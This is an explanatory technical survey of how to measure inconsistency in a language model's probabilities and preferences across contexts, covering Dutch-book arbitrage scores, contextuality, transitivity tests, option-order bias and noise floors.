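# Measuring inconsistency among a language model's beliefs and preferences across contexts

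## How answers that are each coherent can fail to fit together

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes replies to whatever people type. Many of those replies include numbers or judgments, such as how likely a storm is, which of two treatments is better, or whether a claim is true. Researchers use "beliefs" and "preferences" as shorthand for patterns in these answers, and the words need not mean more than that. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) treat coherence as a property of responses, which may or may not match beliefs in any deeper sense.

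An answer's context is the prompt, including its wording, format and language, and the other questions that come with it. Elicitation is the procedure that turns a model's responses into probabilities, choices or rankings. Answers are locally coherent when those within one context, or to one small group of questions, break no consistency rule. They are globally inconsistent when no single probability distribution, ranking or assignment of answers reproduces all of them. A model's answers can easily be both, because many consistency rules involve three or more answers, and checking one or two at a time can't reveal a violation of such a rule.

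### Three small cases

Andrews and Sarkar asked models for probabilities about the next day's return on a stock, one question per session so that no answer could influence another. In one especially incoherent draw, the probabilities were 0.4000 for a return between zero and one standard deviation below zero (roughly, a usual day's fall), 0.3833 for a return between zero and one standard deviation above, and 0.8167 for the whole range from one below to one above. The two smaller ranges do not overlap and together make up the large one, so its probability must equal the sum of theirs, 0.7833.

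Any two of these three numbers are compatible, because the parts add up to less than one and each part is smaller than the whole. All three together are impossible because they violate additivity, which requires the probabilities of the parts to add up to the probability of the whole. Additivity is one of the basic axioms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, and Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can turn any violation of it into a sure profit.

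Hess and Levine (2024) give the general definition in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*. A list of probabilities is coherent if some single probability distribution produces every number on it, and all such lists form the coherent set. Some conditions for membership are equations, as with the stock, and others are inequalities. Suppose the probability of warm weather tomorrow is 0.8, of rain 0.7, and of warm rain 0.4. The probability of "warm or rainy" would then have to be 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.1. No probability can exceed 1, so the three numbers are incoherent even if nobody asks about "warm or rainy".

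Preferences can fail to fit together in the same way. Choosing A over B and B over C fits the ranking A, B, C, and choosing B over C and C over A fits the ranking B, C, A. But all three choices together form a cycle, which no ranking fits. They violate transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that without transitivity no utility function exists, meaning that options can't be scored so that the preferred one always has the higher score.

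The last case comes from a story that the mathematician Ernst Specker published in 1960. *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) retells and analyses it. A seer shows his daughter's suitors three closed boxes, each with or without a gem. A suitor predicts the contents of all three, then has to open two that he predicted were both full or both empty. He always finds exactly one gem, sometimes in one box and sometimes in the other. A suitor who guesses at random among the eight possible fillings should be right about both boxes one time in four, but no suitor ever is.

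Suppose we replace the boxes with three yes/no questions, ask a model two at a time, and always get two different answers. Each pair of answers is unremarkable on its own. But no fixed assignment of yes and no to the three questions could produce this pattern, because at least two questions would have the same answer. The pattern also depends on never asking all three questions in one context, since two of the three answers would then have to match.

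Abramsky, Barbosa and colleagues (2015), in *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox*, describe such data as "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent" and find the same structure in quantum physics, databases and old logical puzzles. In one puzzle, each statement in a series says that the next is true, except the last, which says that the first is false. The statements contradict each other as a set, but removing any one makes the rest consistent. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, give a simpler example with three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two of these could be true together, but all three would make blue the same as red.

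### Answers that differ and answers that cannot be joined

In the stock example, no question was asked twice. A model can also fail in a simpler way, by giving different answers to the same question in two contexts. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, whether direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027. In a separate chat, they asked whether the death toll would reach four figures before 2027. The model gave a probability of 3% in the first chat and 10% in the second. The same proposition should have the same probability however one asks. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, calls this rule the law of one price, a term borrowed from economics.

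Answers show signalling when the frequencies of the answers to one question change with the other questions or text around it. The term comes from physics experiments with two separate parties, Alice and Bob, in which Alice could send Bob a message if her choice of measurement changed the statistics of his results.

Specker's boxes show that answers can fail to fit together even without signalling. Suppose each of the three yes/no questions gets a yes half the time, whichever question is asked with it. Comparing the answers to the same question across pairs then reveals no discrepancy, but no assignment of answers to all three questions fits every pair. In *The Contextual Fraction as a Measure of Contextuality*, Abramsky, Barbosa and Mansfield (2017) first require any two contexts to give the same probabilities for the questions they share. They then ask whether a single distribution over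 all the answers could produce the data. Their contextual fraction is the share of the behaviour that no such distribution can account for.

This distinction affects which repairs work. Averaging over both wordings would give one number for the India–Pakistan question, but it would not fix the three boxes, whose averages already agree. It also would not fix another pair of answers that Filbry and colleagues got from Gemini, which gave a 50% chance that a Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election and a 55% chance that someone who is not a Democrat wins. These add up to 105%, and each question has only one answer, so there is nothing to average.

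When Filbry and colleagues put related questions into one dialogue instead of separate chats, violations fell sharply in all three models they tested. They conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules but carry no common representation from one conversation to the next. Users would see much the same pattern, with answers that are coherent within a conversation but inconsistent across conversations.

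### Three options in a circle

We can use one small example to compare very different kinds of measures. There are three options, A, B and C, and each of three contexts offers one pair. A model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability q. The resulting cycle is strong at q = 0.9 and weak at q = 0.6.

Could a chooser with orderly preferences behave like this? The answer depends on how much wavering "orderly" allows. A generous reading is the mixture of rankings, a chooser who draws a complete ranking at random each time and follows it without error. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, credit the idea to Block and Marschak in 1960. Three options have six rankings:

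| Ranking, best first | A over B | B over C | C over A | Choices that fit the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| B, C, A | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| C, A, B | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| C, B, A | no | no | yes | 1 |
| B, A, C | no | yes | no | 1 |
| A, C, B | yes | no | no | 1 |

No ranking satisfies more than two of the three choices. A mixture is a weighted average of rankings, so it cannot satisfy more than two on average. In the example, this average is q + q + q, so 3q ≤ 2 and q ≤ 2/3. A chooser who picks each of the top three rows with equal probability reaches exactly 2/3.

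For q = 0.9 the sum is 2.7, well above what any mixture of rankings can reach. A mixture can produce q = 0.6 if the top three rows share a total weight of 0.8 equally and the bottom three share 0.2 equally. Every choice in the circle then has probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

Song and colleagues state the same limit as an inequality. A mixture of rankings must satisfy P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1 for every three options, where P(AB) is the probability of choosing A over B. In the example, P(AB) and P(BC) are both q and P(AC) is 1 − q, so the left side is 3q − 1 and q can again be at most 2/3. For up to five options, choice probabilities fit a mixture of rankings exactly when they satisfy these inequalities, none is negative, and the two probabilities for each pair add up to one.

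The weak circle at q = 0.6 passes the test for a mixture of rankings, so it could come from a chooser who keeps changing rankings. It could not come from a chooser who has one fixed ranking and makes mistakes no more than half the time on any pair. Such a chooser would pick the higher-ranked option at least half the time in every pair, but at q = 0.6 the majority choices still run in a circle, so any fixed ranking would contradict at least one of them.

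### Wrong answers, random answers and bad values

A model can be coherent and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who assigns probability one to every stock rising by precisely 150%, which breaks no rule of probability. Incoherence, however, proves that some number is wrong, because three numbers that cannot all belong to one distribution cannot all be correct. It doesn't show which number is wrong, but it can be detected before the outcome is known. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the events happen, can be measured only once outcomes are known, and Filbry and colleagues call it an external and orthogonal criterion.

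Randomness is easier to confuse with inconsistency. A model that settles every choice by a coin flip has q = 0.5 and comfortably passes the mixture test, but its pass is not evidence of well-ordered preferences. Song and colleagues found that more models passed when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. They suspect this happened because the choice probabilities moved towards one half.

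The opposite mistake is to take ordinary variation for circular preferences. Brown and colleagues reanalysed a brain-imaging study of 30 people who had each chosen between pairs of lotteries 200 times. The original study introduced a numerical index of intransitivity, which classified 18 participants as intransitive. When Brown and colleagues compared explicit models of choice instead, a model that permits intransitive preferences fit seven participants best, a transitive model fit 14 best, and the evidence for the other nine was inconclusive. Much of the apparent irrationality therefore came from the index. For example, a mixture of rankings fit the choices of one participant with a high index well.

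Consistency is evidence about whether a model has a single set of values to examine, but finding out whether those values are good takes other methods. A model that always preferred the more harmful option would have transitive preferences and get a perfect score on every test in this family. A model with decent values might still prefer charity A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### What to ask of a measure

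Thimm (2012), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, drew up a list of requirements for expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists. Abramsky and colleagues drew up another for the contextual fraction. Put together and applied to a model's answers, they come to roughly this:

- The score is zero when the answers fit together and positive whenever they do not.
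- It is graded, so that larger faults score higher. Filbry and colleagues deliberately give this up and record only whether a violation occurs, since a bettor can enlarge any sure profit by raising the stakes. By their count, 50% and 55% for an event and its negation are as bad as 35% and 88%, which Gemini gave for a Chinese blockade of Taiwan.
- It is continuous, so that a tiny change in one answer cannot make the score jump.
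- It does not fall when new answers come in, and it does not move at all for answers that play no part in any contradiction.
- It is comparable across question sets, for instance because it always lies between 0 and 1.
- A computer can calculate it in reasonable time.
- It helps to locate the fault.

These properties can conflict. Thimm's own measure is the smallest total change to the stated probabilities that makes them coherent. In an example from Thimm, restated here in terms of weather, four statements put the chance of wind at 0.5, the chance of rain at 0.6 if it is windy and 0.8 if it is calm, and the overall chance of rain at 0.2. The first three imply that the overall chance of rain is 0.7, so the smallest correction is to raise the last number by 0.5, which gives a score of 0.5. To compare sets of different sizes, Thimm divides by the number of statements, which gives 0.125. Adding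 a fifth statement on an unrelated subject lowers the result to 0.1, although the original inconsistency remains. The divided version therefore lacks the fourth property above, although Thimm claims that it keeps them all. Any average over questions has the same problem, because adding questions that involve no inconsistency lowers the score.

Most of the calculations use linear programs. A linear program is the problem of choosing numbers to make a weighted sum of them as large or as small as possible, subject to conditions on other weighted sums of the same numbers. A condition might be that one total equals one, that another is at most 0.9, or that no number is negative. The 2/3 bound comes from a linear program whose unknowns are q and the weights of the six rankings. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The weights of the three rankings with A above B must add up to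 q, and likewise for B above C and for C above A. The largest q that meets these conditions is 2/3, which standard software finds along with a set of weights that achieves it.

Linear programs also help locate the inconsistency. Each has a dual, a second linear program whose solution proves that no better value exists for the first. For the circle, the dual gives the inequality 3q ≤ 2. Every mixture of rankings satisfies it, but at q = 0.9 the left side exceeds 2 by 0.7. Abramsky and colleagues use the dual to produce such an inequality for any set of overlapping contexts. Thimm divides responsibility for the inconsistency among individual statements using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint result among its contributors. Sometimes no single statement is responsible. In a perfect circle, for example, the three choices are equally responsible, and reversing any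 one of them restores a ranking.

A linear program of this kind grows quickly because it needs an unknown for every possible state of affairs, and thirty unrelated yes/no questions already have more than a billion combinations of answers. Checking full coherence is NP-complete, as Dragonevskiy notes, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large set of questions. Checking small groups of related questions still takes little compute, but it can miss contradictions that only a larger group reveals. In practice, a score therefore applies only to the set of questions used to compute it. On Andrews and Sarkar's measure, adding events to the set can raise the score but never lower it.

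## Choosing the questions and deciding which answers must agree

An inconsistency score depends on the model's answers, but also on which questions the tester chooses and which relations the tester decides should hold among the answers. For example, Gemini's 3% and 10% for the India–Pakistan question are inconsistent only if the two wordings mean the same thing. The score also depends on whether the tester asks the questions together, what role the prompt gives the model, and what form the answers take.

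### Relations among the questions

The safest relations to test are those the tester builds into the questions. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests dividing the possible outcomes into cells that do not overlap and defining every event as a combination of cells. The logical relations among the events then follow from the definitions. In their stock experiment, Andrews and Sarkar divided the next day's return into four cells. These can be combined in 16 ways, which leaves 14 events to ask about after excluding the impossible event and the certain one.

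Deciding which answers must agree takes more judgment when the questions are in ordinary language. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) required answers to agree across paraphrases, across translations, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question, and across related questions on one topic. The case for the last requirement is weaker, since someone can oppose euthanasia morally without wanting it banned. Paraphrases also need checking, because they can change a question's meaning. The researchers removed three from one set of 657 for this reason, including a pair that asked whether the government "should" provide a path to citizenship and whether doing so is its "responsibility". On more than 8,000 questions, the large models were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants.

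A rule of logic can also differ from everyday speech. In formal logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false, but few people use "if" that way. Dragonevskiy excluded questions with conditionals from the main measure because a model that broke the formal rule might have understood the sentence the way most people do.

Some questions are so easy to answer coherently that they test little. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested the law of total probability, under which the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose a news source is careful with probability 0.7, and its report is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The report is then true with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If both conditional probabilities were 0.8, the answer would be 0.8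 however likely the model thought the source was to be careful, and the test would miss any error in that estimate. Potash kept only items whose conditional probabilities differed by at least 0.10 to 0.15 and whose correct answers lay between 0.1 and 0.9.

### Why a good text predictor answers differently by context

Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Dragonevskiy proves that a model that does this perfectly can still give answers that disagree across contexts. Suppose two authors wrote equal amounts of the training text, and one always asserts a certain claim while the other always denies it. Each author writes in their own favourite style with probability (1 + r)/2 and in the other's favourite style the rest of the time. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly style indicates the author.

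By Bayes' rule, a passage in the first author's favourite style comes from that author with probability (1 + r)/2. The best possible predictor therefore gives the claim a probability of (1 + r)/2 in that style and (1 − r)/2 in the other style. With r = 0.2, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

The answers are coherent within each style, since the probabilities of the claim and its negation sum to 1, but they violate the law of one price across styles. If the model's probabilities set the price of a ticket that pays 1 when the claim is true, a bettor can buy a ticket for 0.4 in one style and sell one for 0.6 in the other. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.2 whether or not the claim is true.

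Dragonevskiy's theorem gives the guaranteed profit as r, the full price difference. That is right for one ticket bought and one sold, but those trades break the paper's rule that the total stake cannot exceed one. With half a ticket on each side, the profit is r/2, or 0.1 in the example. This matches the distance to the nearest coherent answers, since a single price of 0.5 is 0.1 away from both stated prices. Dragonevskiy's training experiments use half the price difference, so the mistake affects only the theorem.

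More text or a larger model would not close this gap, because training scores each prediction in its own context and never compares the probabilities of the same claim in two contexts. The theorem shows that text prediction alone doesn't prevent inconsistency. It doesn't prove that chat models must be inconsistent, since they are trained further after this stage.

One could defend a predictor that lets style affect its answers, because style is evidence about the author and a rational reasoner uses evidence. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but applies the law of one price only to wordings that whoever deploys the model has declared equivalent. Users choose a language or format freely, and their choice carries no evidence about the claim, even if it once carried evidence about an author.

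The reply is sound when the declaration is correct. But a question full of medical jargon may well concern a different kind of case from one in plain words, in which case different answers can both be correct. A tester who is unsure whether two wordings should get the same answer can leave them unlinked, or use Contextuality-by-Default, a method that allows for differences caused by wording and counts only the inconsistency beyond them.

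### Sessions and roles

Filbry and colleagues found that violations become rarer when related questions share a conversation. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into one query, the answers of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, were almost perfectly coherent, and the remaining error was about as large as rounding would cause. Their main results still come from separate sessions, because in practice different questions come from users who share no context. The choice depends on whether the tester wants to know if a model can apply the rules or if different users receive answers that fit together.

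The evaluator must also decide what role to give the model. In the two-author example, telling the model to answer as the first author would remove the gap, because the best predictor would then be certain of the claim in either style. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role, since it is not clear that answers should agree across roles. Andrews and Sarkar follow this advice and always tell the model that it is a probabilistic forecaster. They still require its answers to stay the same when the user makes a passing remark, for instance about coffee, and such remarks often raise the betting loss.

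*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses a stricter test, in which answers must agree across roles. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express different cultural values, and models then rated the same letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant and a career coach. On long-term versus short-term orientation, the average rating ranged from 2.92 in the job applicant role to 3.74. Khan and colleagues call the change of role trivial, but this is debatable because a manager and an applicant could reasonably want different things from a letter.

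Fixing a role can itself make a model less consistent. Andrews cites a 2025 result by Wen that personas such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models' spending choices considerably less consistent. A score measured in one role therefore may not hold for the same model in another role or with no role.

### The order of the options

Preference tests usually offer two options, and the order matters. If a model always picks the first option, then asking it "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" produces a cycle: it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, even though it has no preferences. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or asking each question equally often in both orders. The same model then picks each option half the time, so q = 0.5 and the cycle disappears.

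Counterbalancing the order of the options can make a model with a position bias look neutral. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) put 18 dilemmas to nine models, 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. Since "B" stood for a different option in each order, the result was an even split, as it would be for an undecided model. The paper therefore recommends also reporting position lock, the share of questions on which a model's most frequent letter is the same in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash locked on all 18 dilemmas and Opus on 11.

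An indifferent model would lock on some dilemmas by chance. Its 20 answers in each order would split ten to ten with probability 0.176, and such ties don't count as locks. Both orders would therefore have a majority letter with probability 0.824 × 0.824 = 0.679. The two letters would match half the time, so the expected lock rate is 0.339, or about 6 of 18 dilemmas. Eleven is clearly more than that, but the 9 of 18 for Claude Sonnet 5 could be luck.

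The interface and the reasoning setting also affect the results. Opus locked on 61% of dilemmas through Anthropic's command-line client, 39% through the developer interface, and 22% with reasoning on. Reports of a model's preferences should therefore include both settings.

### Format changes the values that a test finds

Khan and colleagues also gave five models survey questions with the answer scale running in either direction, and asked for either a label or the full text of the answer. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

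Mazeika and colleagues used forced-choice questions and reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs and added a "no preference" option, which GPT-4o chose every time. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because a model with no preference still has to pick an answer when forced to choose. So the forced choices alone are poor evidence that GPT-4o values some lives more than others.

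A model can also favour different values in long answers than in short ones. Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, used 1,360 everyday dilemmas and a list of 301 values. In the short format, models chose one of two actions, and an algorithm inferred which values they favoured. In the long format, they wrote ten arguments and were asked to begin with the values they considered most important. In one dilemma, a technician finds illegal content on a client's computer. Llama 3 8B chose not to report it, which favours privacy, but in the long format it often argued for reporting before it mentioned privacy.

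Across all the values, short and long answers correlated at only 0.12 for Llama and 0.38 for the much larger Qwen2 72B. Repeated long answers from the same model correlated at 0.36 for Llama and 0.39 for Qwen. Qwen's short answers therefore agreed with its long ones about as well as the long ones agreed with each other, so the low correlation between its formats may be largely due to noise. For Llama, changing the format made a real difference. The comparison is rough because Nair and Wang calculated the two kinds of correlation slightly differently.

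*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats on 5,144 situations and 35 model configurations (a model plus its settings). The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in both orders, and wrote free answers. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Ten of the 17 met all the requirements for a reliable effect, including a consistent direction across four collections of dilemmas.

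The researchers also ranked ten basic human values by how strongly the answers in each format expressed them. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. The correlations with free answers may be lower partly because of the software that detects values in free text. The main program found no values in almost half of the free answers, while the four alternatives found some in at least 96%. Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support a single value profile for each model, and they report the formats separately.

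Sometimes the error is entirely in how the tester reads the answer. Dragonevskiy calculated probabilities from the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each reply. In one format, the label of an option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. Another format used numbered options, and its results barely correlated with those of the other two. A routine check that the model was giving recognisable answers did not detect either problem, and Dragonevskiy found them only by comparing formats.

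### Setting a noise floor

Random variation alone can produce a positive inconsistency score. Suppose a model's answers for an event and its negation both average 50%, but each varies by a few points between sessions. The two answers will rarely add up to exactly 100%. Because the score counts a gap in either direction as inconsistency, the gaps don't cancel, and the average score is positive even though the average answers are coherent. A score should therefore be compared with a noise floor, which is the score a coherent but equally noisy responder would get.

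The first step is to repeat the questions, which published designs do in widely different ways. Two of these designs come from preference studies: *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which uses 100 "ladders" of seven graded statements each, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026).

| Study | Questions | Answers per question | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Sarkar | 14 events on each of 100 stock-days | 5 for the main model, 1 for the others | chance only |
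| Potash | probabilities for 95 items | 1, or 3 for some items | wording |
| Won and colleagues | 18 dilemmas | 40 | option order |
| *Incoherent Values?* | 210 comparisons per ladder | 20, at temperature 0 | option order |
| *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* | every pair of items in four datasets | at least 8 | four prompts, both orders |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | 5,144 situations | 1 per format and order, at temperature 0 | format and option order |

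The number of repeats needed depends on the model. In Andrews and Sarkar's main experiment, 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes, so averaging them removed little of the incoherence. The average guaranteed profit was 0.0021, and rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005. Other models' answers can vary more between runs. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports agreement across ten runs using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On one survey measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored about 0.97, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60.

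Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal how much the answers depend on harmless details of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate doesn't by itself show gender bias. A claim that some feature of the context affects a model should therefore include a comparison with paraphrases that alter about as much text.

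Potash separates the two sources of error with a formula. For each item, the gap is the difference between the model's direct answer and the one its other answers imply. Potash measures it in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Some items appear in three wordings, and σ² is the average variance of the gap across them. The part that persists across wordings is then

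persistent gap² = average over items of (mean gap)² − σ²/3.

The last term removes the noise that remains after averaging three wordings. Without it, a coherent but noisy model would seem to have a persistent fault. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's persistent gap was 0.11 and Gemini's was 0.28, and only Gemini's was clearly above zero. Averaging over several wordings would therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency but little of Gemini's.

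The final step is to simulate a coherent responder with the same number of trials. For the three options in a circle, with 20 independent answers for each pair, the coherent responder hardest to distinguish from an incoherent one is a mixture of rankings at its limit, q = 2/3. It follows the circle in 40 of 60 answers on average, but by chance it exceeds 40 in about 45% of simulated tests. It reaches at least 47 in only about 3%, so a threshold of 47 keeps the false alarm rate below 5%.

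The strong circle, with q = 0.9, averages 54 and reaches this threshold more than 99% of the time. The weak circle, with q = 0.6, averages 36, which is within the limit, but it exceeds 40 in about 12% of tests. In those tests, a tester without a noise floor would falsely report an inconsistency. Collecting more answers lets the test detect smaller inconsistencies. With 20 answers per pair, the three observed frequencies must add up to 2.35 before the result is convincing, but with 200 a total of about 2.1 is enough.

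The same method works for probabilities. The tester starts from the coherent set of answers closest to the model's, adds random errors as large as those found by repeating the questions, scores the result, and repeats this simulation many times. The model's score should exceed nearly all of the simulated scores to count as evidence of inconsistency. The simulation must also reflect how the model generates its answers. At temperature 0 a model mostly repeats itself, so 20 answers to one prompt may provide little more information than one, and new wordings are more informative than further repeats.

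## Scoring probabilities by the loss a bettor can guarantee

The standard measure of inconsistency among a model's probabilities is the amount a bettor could be certain of winning if each probability were treated as the price of a bet.

### De Finetti's theorem

As in the two-author example, each price is for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and a bettor can buy or sell any number of tickets. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the model's prices that makes the model lose whatever happens. De Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite list of probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it.

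Half of the theorem, that a coherent list allows no Dutch book, is easy to prove. If a single distribution produces every number on the list, then each ticket's average value under that distribution equals its price, so any set of bets has an average profit of zero. A Dutch book makes a profit in every outcome, so its average profit would have to be positive, which contradicts this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this half to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955. The other half, that every incoherent list allows a Dutch book, follows from the duality argument below.

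The Encyclopedia entry notes that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, and that a bettor who took the opposite side of every bet would give that person a sure gain. These are serious objections to the claim that incoherence is irrational because it costs money. They matter less for measurement, where the bets are imaginary and the guaranteed profit is used only to show how incoherent the prices are.

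### From answers to a linear program

The stock example shows each step. The events are the things the tester asks about: a usual fall, a usual rise, and either of the two. The atoms are the finest outcomes that these events distinguish, which here are a usual fall, a usual rise, and any larger move. The incidence matrix M has a 1 wherever an atom belongs to an event and a 0 elsewhere:

| Event | Stated probability | Usual fall | Usual rise | Larger move |
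|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual fall | 0.4000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Usual rise | 0.3833 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either | 0.8167 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The stake bᵢ is the number of tickets the bettor buys on event i, and a negative stake means selling. Each ticket costs the stated probability pᵢ. If atom j occurs, the bettor's total profit is

profit in atom j = sum over events of bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

The bettor chooses stakes to maximise the smallest of these profits. Without a limit, doubling every stake would double the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar require the absolute values of the stakes to add up to at most 1. The arbitrage profit is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee under this limit. To compute it with a linear program, we split each stake into nonnegative numbers of tickets bought and sold, then maximise a number t, requiring the profit in every atom to be at least t.

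In the example, the two parts together cost 0.7833 and the whole costs 0.8167. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a ticket on the whole for 0.2722. The payouts cancel in all three atoms, so the bettor keeps 0.0111 whatever the stock does. Andrews and Sarkar's program could bet on all 14 events, but its best portfolio used only these three, so the nonzero stakes show which answers are inconsistent with each other.

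### Why the profit is also a distance

The arbitrage profit is also the smallest number d for which changing each answer by at most d can make the list coherent. This is the list's sup-norm distance, or Chebyshev distance, to the coherent set, where the distance between two lists is the largest difference between corresponding answers. In the stock example, we can make the answers coherent by raising each part and lowering the whole by about 0.0111. Smaller changes would not close the gap of 0.0334, because there are only three answers to change.

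To prove one direction, suppose some coherent list lies within d of the stated one. Under the probability distribution that produces the coherent list, each ticket's average value differs from its price by at most d, so a bettor with a total stake of 1 can't make more than d on average. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit, so it is also at most d.

For the other direction, Andrews and Sarkar imagine, in effect, a game between the bettor, who chooses the stakes b, and an opponent, who chooses a distribution π over the atoms to keep the bettor's average profit low. If the bettor moves first, the opponent puts all the weight on the bettor's worst atom, and the result is the guaranteed profit. If the opponent moves first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the event whose probability under π differs most from its price. The opponent's best choice is then the distribution that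 makes this largest difference as small as possible. The minimax theorem says that the order of moves makes no difference in a game of this kind, so

max over b of min over π of b·(Mπ − p) = min over π of the largest |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|.

Here Mπ is the list of event probabilities that π produces. The left side is the arbitrage profit, and the right side is the distance to the coherent set. This distance is positive for every incoherent list, so a bettor can make a sure profit from any such list, which is the remaining half of de Finetti's theorem.

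Viewing the score as a distance shows that if no answer changes by more than 0.01, the score can't change by more than 0.01. It also shows that averaging several sets of answers before scoring them gives a result no higher than the average of their separate scores.

We can also read the score as a safety margin. Suppose the model quoted a range for each event, and the bettor had to buy at the top of the range and sell at the bottom. Dragonevskiy restates a 1991 result by Walley that such ranges avoid a sure loss exactly when we can pick one probability from each range to form a coherent list. The arbitrage profit is therefore the smallest margin we could add on both sides of every answer to protect the model from a sure loss. In the stock example, this is just over one percentage point.

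### The three options as bets

We can score the three-option example by treating A, B and C as runners. The model gives probability q to each of three events: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The atoms are the six finishing orders. The earlier table of rankings is the transpose of the incidence matrix, with "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0.

No finishing order makes more than two of the three events true. The bettor sells a third of a ticket on each, collects q, and pays out at most 2/3, which guarantees a profit of q − 2/3. This profit is 0.233 for the strong circle, where q = 0.9. No portfolio guarantees more, because lowering all three answers by 0.233 makes them coherent. The score is zero for the weak circle, where q = 0.6, because a mixture of rankings produces exactly these probabilities.

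If q describes choices rather than beliefs, there is no race to bet on, and the score measures the distance from the choice frequencies to the nearest mixture of rankings. The score is therefore as lenient as the mixture test, and coin-flip choices also score zero.

### Other limits on the bets

Capping the total stake is only one of several reasonable limits, and different limits can rank the same models differently.

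In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) limit the stake on each bet to 1 instead of limiting the total, a choice Staffel defended in 2019. The largest guaranteed loss then equals the Manhattan distance to the nearest coherent list, which is the sum of the changes required to reach it. They credit this result to *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015). Thimm's smallest total change is the same kind of distance. Against the strong circle, the bettor sells one full ticket on each event, collects 2.7 and pays out at most 2, so the score is 0.7.

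The Manhattan and Chebyshev distances both belong to a family called the p-norms. A p-norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Setting p = 1 gives the Manhattan distance, and p = 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest change counts for more, and in the limit only the largest change matters, which gives the Chebyshev distance. Dragonevskiy credits Potyka with a 2014 study of inconsistency measures built on this family.

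*Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) compares the sure loss with the money one side must set aside to cover its bets. On a ticket priced at 0.9, the buyer can lose 0.9 and the seller can lose 0.1. The rate of loss is the sure loss divided by the amount the incoherent bookmaker sets aside, and the rate of profit is the sure loss divided by the amount the gambler sets aside. For the strong circle, the model buys three tickets and sets aside 2.7, while the bettor sets aside 0.3. The sure loss is 0.7, so the rate of loss is 0.7/2.7 = 0.259 and the rate of profit is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33.

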